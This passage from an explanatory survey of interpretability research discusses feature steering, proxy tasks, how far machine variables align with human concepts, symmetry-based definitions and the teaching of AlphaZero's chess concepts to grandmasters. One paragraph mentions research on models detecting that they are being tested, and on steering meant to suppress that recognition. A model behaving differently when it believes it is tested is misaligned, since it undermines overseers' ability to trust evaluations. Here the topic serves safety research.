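A score of 0.25 means that the side effects added up to four times the intended effect. Since the total covers seven to nine values of other concepts, a typical side effect was about half as large as the intended one. Stronger correlations between the concepts did not consistently lower the scores. Sparse shift autoencoders had been among the best unsupervised methods at identifying the concepts, but their features were not selective.

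One possible explanation for the low selectivity was that the features interfered with each other, so Mueller and colleagues steered two features at once and compared the combined effect with the sum of their separate effects. These agreed almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1. Effects can add in this way even when selectivity is low. Suppose one feature raises sentiment by 2 and tense by 1, and another raises tense by 2. Together they raise tense by 3, as addition predicts, but the first feature still changes both concepts.

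The experiment used simple artificial sentences, only four concepts and very strong steering. It also measured the effects with probes rather than in the models' written output, so some of the side effects might not appear in the text. Even so, it suggests a limit to identifiability guarantees. A theorem may guarantee that a feature tracks one concept at one layer, but later layers can use that feature to compute several other concepts.

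### Is success on well-chosen tasks enough?

If it is so hard to establish what a model uses, perhaps researchers should judge interpretability by what it helps them do. Neel Nanda and his colleagues at Google DeepMind take this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Their team used to try to reverse-engineer models in detail, but now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures progress on proxy tasks, tests that researchers can run on today's models. They advise researchers to start with simple methods, such as prompting, probing and steering, and to develop new ones only when these fail.

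*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) supports the argument with Anthropic's research on whether a Claude Sonnet model could detect that it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods. AxBench also supports the argument, since prompting steered models better than any method that used their activations. A proxy task also protects researchers from treating a low reconstruction error or a convincing feature description as proof that a method has found something real, a mistake that Joshi and colleagues worry about too.

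Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is useful only if it carries over to the situations that matter. Suppose every safety test in a proxy task contains the phrase "this is a hypothetical scenario". A steering vector that appears to stop a model from recognising tests may only stop it from responding to that phrase, and so fail on tests worded differently. To rule this out, researchers need tests without the phrase and ordinary conversations that contain it. Identifiability theory leads to the same requirement, as it did for sentiment and topic.

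A pragmatist could accept this and add those cases to the proxy task without using any theorem. This is probably enough when people can collect examples of the conditions they care about, as with a filter for fraudulent messages. Theory is more useful when they can't, for example when a company wants to know how a model will behave once it is capable enough to recognise tests that no one has written yet. Even then, the theory helps only if its assumptions hold in the new conditions, and researchers would have no data from those conditions to check whether they do.

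Joshi and colleagues propose a different minimum guarantee for each purpose. They suggest that recovery up to an affine map is enough for a yes-or-no classifier, that steering may need only blockwise recovery, and that editing a single fact requires recovering each variable separately. They list testing these proposals as a question for future research. The entanglement experiments suggest that for steering, at least, analysts will also have to measure what else changes.

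## When does a recovered variable mean what people mean by the concept?

A person may not understand a variable's value even when a method recovers the variable uniquely and experiments show that the model uses it. One possible reason is the way the model codes the variable. Suppose people grade the redness of berries from 0 to 3, and a model stores these grades as 2, 0, 3 and 1. The code loses no information, but nobody could tell from a rise in the number whether a berry had become redder.

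Another reason is that people's concepts need not be the variables that generated the data. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, point out that biological processes in the tree make an apple look ripe, but most people know nothing about these processes and judge ripeness by redness. Concepts also depend on a person's perception and training. A colour-blind person may be unable to distinguish some of the wavelengths that produced a photograph, and the word "intraepithelial" may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but meaningless to a patient. Marconato and colleagues therefore treat interpretability as relative to a particular person, and include that person in their mathematical model.

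### Naming variables by turning knobs

In this model, hidden factors produce a photograph. The machine encodes the photograph in its own variables, while a person describes it by assigning values to her own named concepts, such as redness and size. She and the machine can communicate if she can transfer those names to its variables without changing what the names mean.

Marconato and colleagues describe the transfer as a game. The person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the machine's variables. She turns the redness knob, which makes the berry redder, and watches the display. If she can work out which variable changes, she calls it "redness".

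The machine's variables are aligned with her concepts if each variable m that she needs to understand has the form

m = μ(h, n),

where h is a single one of her concepts and n is independent noise. While h stays fixed, turning the other knobs must not affect m. Averaged over the noise, m must also always rise as h rises, or always fall. Several variables may track the same concept, as temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit do.

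Here are three noise-free variables that might be named "redness". A is 2 × redness + 1, B is redness + size, and C is the shuffled code from above.

| Redness | Size | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

When the person turns only the redness knob, A and B both rise steadily, so either could represent redness. But B also changes when she turns the size knob. C, like A, does not change with size, but it jumps up and down as the berry reddens, which leaves A as the only aligned variable.

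Marconato and colleagues prove that the condition on the other knobs is equivalent to disentanglement. Alignment is a stronger requirement, since C is disentangled but still unreadable. The difference matters most for concepts that come in separate grades. Theorems that recover a continuous variable up to a smooth invertible function of itself rule out shuffling, because a continuous function of one number that never repeats a value must always rise or always fall. But these theorems align the machine with the variables that generated the data, which may not be the person's concepts.

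The definition also covers concepts that a machine represents as a group. For example, the machine might store an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates. Mixing within the group is acceptable if the person can anticipate how the machine's variables will respond. Marconato and colleagues say that whether she can do this depends on her knowledge and cognitive limits, and that user studies can test it.

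If one concept influences another, the machine's variable for the first should influence its variable for the second. A person who heats a piece of metal expects its colour to change, so they would not accept the name "temperature" for a variable that could rise without affecting the variable for colour.

### Why aligned variables do not leak

An aligned variable cannot carry hidden information about other concepts, so alignment rules out the concept leakage measured in bottleneck models. Suppose redness and size are each 0 or 1, independently and with equal probability. If B is 0 or 2, it reveals the size. If B is 1, which happens half the time, either size is equally likely. B therefore reduces the uncertainty about size from 1 bit to 0.5 bits, whereas A does not reduce it.

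Marconato and colleagues define leakage as how much the variables improve the best possible prediction on a task that depends only on things they should not contain. Redness and size are correlated in real berries, so even an aligned variable for redness would help predict size. To exclude this legitimate correlation, their definition requires size to be set independently of everything else.

Earlier researchers had blamed leakage on continuous scores for yes-or-no concepts. Marconato and colleagues argue that the cause is a failure to separate concepts, which continuous scores merely make easier. They also warn that separation can fail on unfamiliar inputs. In one of their examples, a model learns the shape and size of figures that always appear in the centre of an image. When the figures move towards the corners, its variables for shape and size start to encode their position as well. A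 person who had played the knob game only with central figures would not have noticed this.

### Designed and pretrained models

In a concept bottleneck model, the definition applies to the concept scores. In a pretrained model, it applies to the concepts that an analyst extracts from the activations, for instance with probes, rather than to the activations.

Extracted concepts need to be checked for faithfulness to the model as well as alignment with the person's concepts. A well-aligned probe may still measure something the model doesn't use, and a variable that accurately describes the model's computation may match nothing the person has a name for.

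Marconato and colleagues argue that models designed for alignment with human concepts also need fewer labels. With 20 yes-or-no concepts, matching a person's concepts to an arbitrary code could take up to 2²⁰, or about a million, labelled examples. If each machine variable already tracks one concept, about 20 interventions are enough, one per variable. The million-example figure is a worst case, and the success of linear probes suggests that many pretrained models would need far fewer.

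Perfect alignment does not guarantee understanding, because a person may be inattentive or overwhelmed by too many concepts. It is also not always necessary, since explaining why an apple looks ripe requires an aligned variable for red but not for blue. Measuring alignment is the larger practical problem. Marconato and colleagues know of no suitable measure for concepts that influence one another, and labels collected from the internet or a language model may not reflect how the intended reader uses a word.

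### Concepts as what interactions reveal

The knob game assumes that someone can change each concept separately. Joshi and colleagues consider what an interpreter can learn when the available interactions are limited. In their example, two iron filings look and weigh the same, but one is magnetised, and only a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, what people can discover in a model depends on what they can do with it, which Joshi and colleagues call its affordances.

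On this view, an interpreter should ask which differences her interactions with a system can reveal, rather than whether its representation contains the true latent variables, since nobody has a list of them for a language model. If an unknown system produces the word "cold", the word might refer to temperature or discomfort, or be used as a metaphor, and she needs further interactions to tell which.

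This view shows how far the evidence goes, but it does not explain when a person understands the result. Two auditors with different tools may find different concepts in the same model, and a variable that responds reliably to an intervention may be as hard to read as the shuffled code. People's concepts enter only through the interactions they choose and how they interpret the results.

### Interpretability as symmetry

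Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, start from a person's ability to predict what a model will do. A symmetry here is a requirement that something stay the same under a certain change. Under their main symmetry, if a model is interpretable to a person, she gets the same answer whether she translates the input into her own concepts and predicts from those, or lets the model answer and translates the result.

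Nobody can check this for every input, since even for black-and-white images of 10 by 10 pixels there are 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities. Three further symmetries make the check manageable. The model should keep only the information that matters for its task, its concepts should translate into a person's concepts, and it should combine them by a kind of rule the person can follow. For example, translating "black" as "noir" is sound but translating it as "un" is not, because only "noir" applies to the same objects as "black".

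The requirement about rules adds something to alignment because a person can understand a model's features without being able to understand how the model combines them. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two features is present. A student who can reason only with weighted sums would use a score such as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and answer "yes" when it is positive. For any weights, the two scores with one feature present add up to the same total as the score with both and the score with neither. The student therefore cannot make the first two scores positive without making at least one of the others positive too. A researcher who can add a correction for both features being present can reproduce the model's answers and understand the model, even if the student understands the features equally well.

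*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) reduces the list to three symmetries and defines a concept's meaning by direction of change. For size, this means that whenever a person judges one object to be larger than another, the model's score for size must be higher too, while a single score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself.

This ordering test rejects both misaligned variables in the berry example. It rejects C because C falls as redness goes from 0 to 1, and B because B is 4 for a large berry of redness 1 but only 2 for a tiny berry of redness 2. But the test can miss leakage when a concept has several levels. The variable 10 × redness + size always ranks redder berries higher, because it runs from 10 to 13 for redness 1 and from 20 to 23 for redness 2. Its last digit still reveals the size, which Marconato and colleagues' definition would not allow.

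To try the test on real models, Barbiero and colleagues made copies of an image of a handwritten digit, each redder than the last, and compared three vision-language models' rankings of the copies with the known order. CLIP, Moondream2 and Qwen2 all made many mistakes and mostly disagreed with one another. Moondream2 and Qwen2 sometimes changed their answer when the same two images swapped places. The researchers then set aside Moondream2's answers and used its image encoder's activations to match each image to the most similar example in a set already sorted by redness. This gave a perfect ranking, so the encoder's activations contained the information, and the errors probably arose when the model turned it into an answer. The test covers one simple concept and compares the models' rankings with the amount of red in the image, not with people's judgements.

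Joshi and colleagues make two criticisms of the earlier paper's symmetry account. First, it does not explain how breaking a symmetry leads to particular failures of existing methods. Second, it may create a streetlight effect, in which researchers look only for structure that suits people and miss other structure that affects the model's behaviour. The experiment with red partly addresses the first criticism, since it links a broken symmetry to unreliable concept labels, which many bottleneck models depend on.

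The second criticism is harder to answer. When Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models to predict words from 623 concepts alone, perplexity was more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding a bypass around the concepts closed most of the gap. They conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of design. But a person cannot read the bypass in terms of the concepts, so the experiment shows only that a model can perform well when part of it is readable.

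A model can use too many concepts for a person to inspect, even if each one is readable. Barbiero and colleagues found that predictions in Steerling-8B, the large concept-based language model described earlier, depended almost entirely on about 500 of its 33,000 labelled concepts. Their calculation left out the model's unlabelled concepts. They consider even 500 too many, but restricting the model to 16 made its predictions worse.

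### Teaching people a machine's concepts

If a machine is better than people at a task, some of its useful concepts may have no human counterpart. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without learning from human games. They then tried to teach the concepts they found to four grandmasters.

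AlphaZero considers many possible continuations of a game before it moves. The researchers compared the activations along the continuation it preferred, z⁺, with those along a worse one, z⁻. They looked for a vector v with few non-zero entries such that

v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

at every step. Such a vector represents something that the better plan has more of throughout. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.

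This produced many vectors, so Schut and colleagues filtered them in two ways. They first trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept, and checked whether it then chose the full program's moves more often in new positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts. They then kept only the vectors that they could reconstruct more accurately from activations for AlphaZero's games than from activations for human games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

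One grandmaster had a chess rating between 2600 and 2700, and the other three had ratings between 2700 and 2800. Each grandmaster first solved four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then saw AlphaZero's preferred moves and calculations for the same puzzles, but no verbal explanation of the concepts. Finally, they solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

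| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Gain in puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 3 of 12 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 2 of 12 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 1 of 16 |

All four grandmasters improved, and together went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. Before the lesson, one of them solved none of the four puzzles for a concept that combined improving one's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. In one of these puzzles, AlphaZero used a bishop to provoke a pawn move, then retreated the bishop. The pawn move weakened the opponent's king and made a later queen sacrifice possible. After studying such examples, the grandmaster solved two of four new puzzles. Another concept, which put space ahead of winning back material, did not transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but missed it in a new one afterwards.

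These results are encouraging but weak evidence that the grandmasters learned the particular concepts. The puzzles may have differed in difficulty, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge, and a gain of one or two puzzles could easily be chance. The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters. Student programs trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less, but without a similar group of people, we cannot tell whether the grandmasters learned a concept or became better at guessing AlphaZero's moves in general. The scores may also understate what the grandmasters learned, because they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

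### New words for new concepts

Schut and colleagues didn't need new words because they relied on the grandmasters' ability to generalise from examples. Joshi and colleagues expect that people will sometimes have to coin words for what they find in a model, and they cite both the chess study and Hewitt and colleagues (2025) for this idea.

A new word would still require alignment, because the person and the machine would have to apply it to the same cases, as with "black" and "noir". The chess puzzles do not test this directly, because a player can find the right move for a different reason. A closer test would be to have a grandmaster rank new positions by how strongly they show the concept, then compare her ranking with the one from AlphaZero's vector. This would be a form of the name-transfer game in which the person learns the concept before naming it.

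Joshi and colleagues use the chess study to raise an objection to their own position. If extracted concepts can already help grandmasters, it may seem unnecessary to prove that the concepts are unique or correspond to anything in particular. They reply, as they do to the pragmatists, that success in one setting may not carry over to another. Chess players can test a new idea by analysing it and playing it, but feedback is slower and less certain in medicine, where Schut and colleagues hope to see similar teaching. If a diagnostic model relied on the mark left by a clinic's scanner, a doctor who learned from its examples might agree with it more often on new images from the same clinic because the doctor had learned to recognise that mark.
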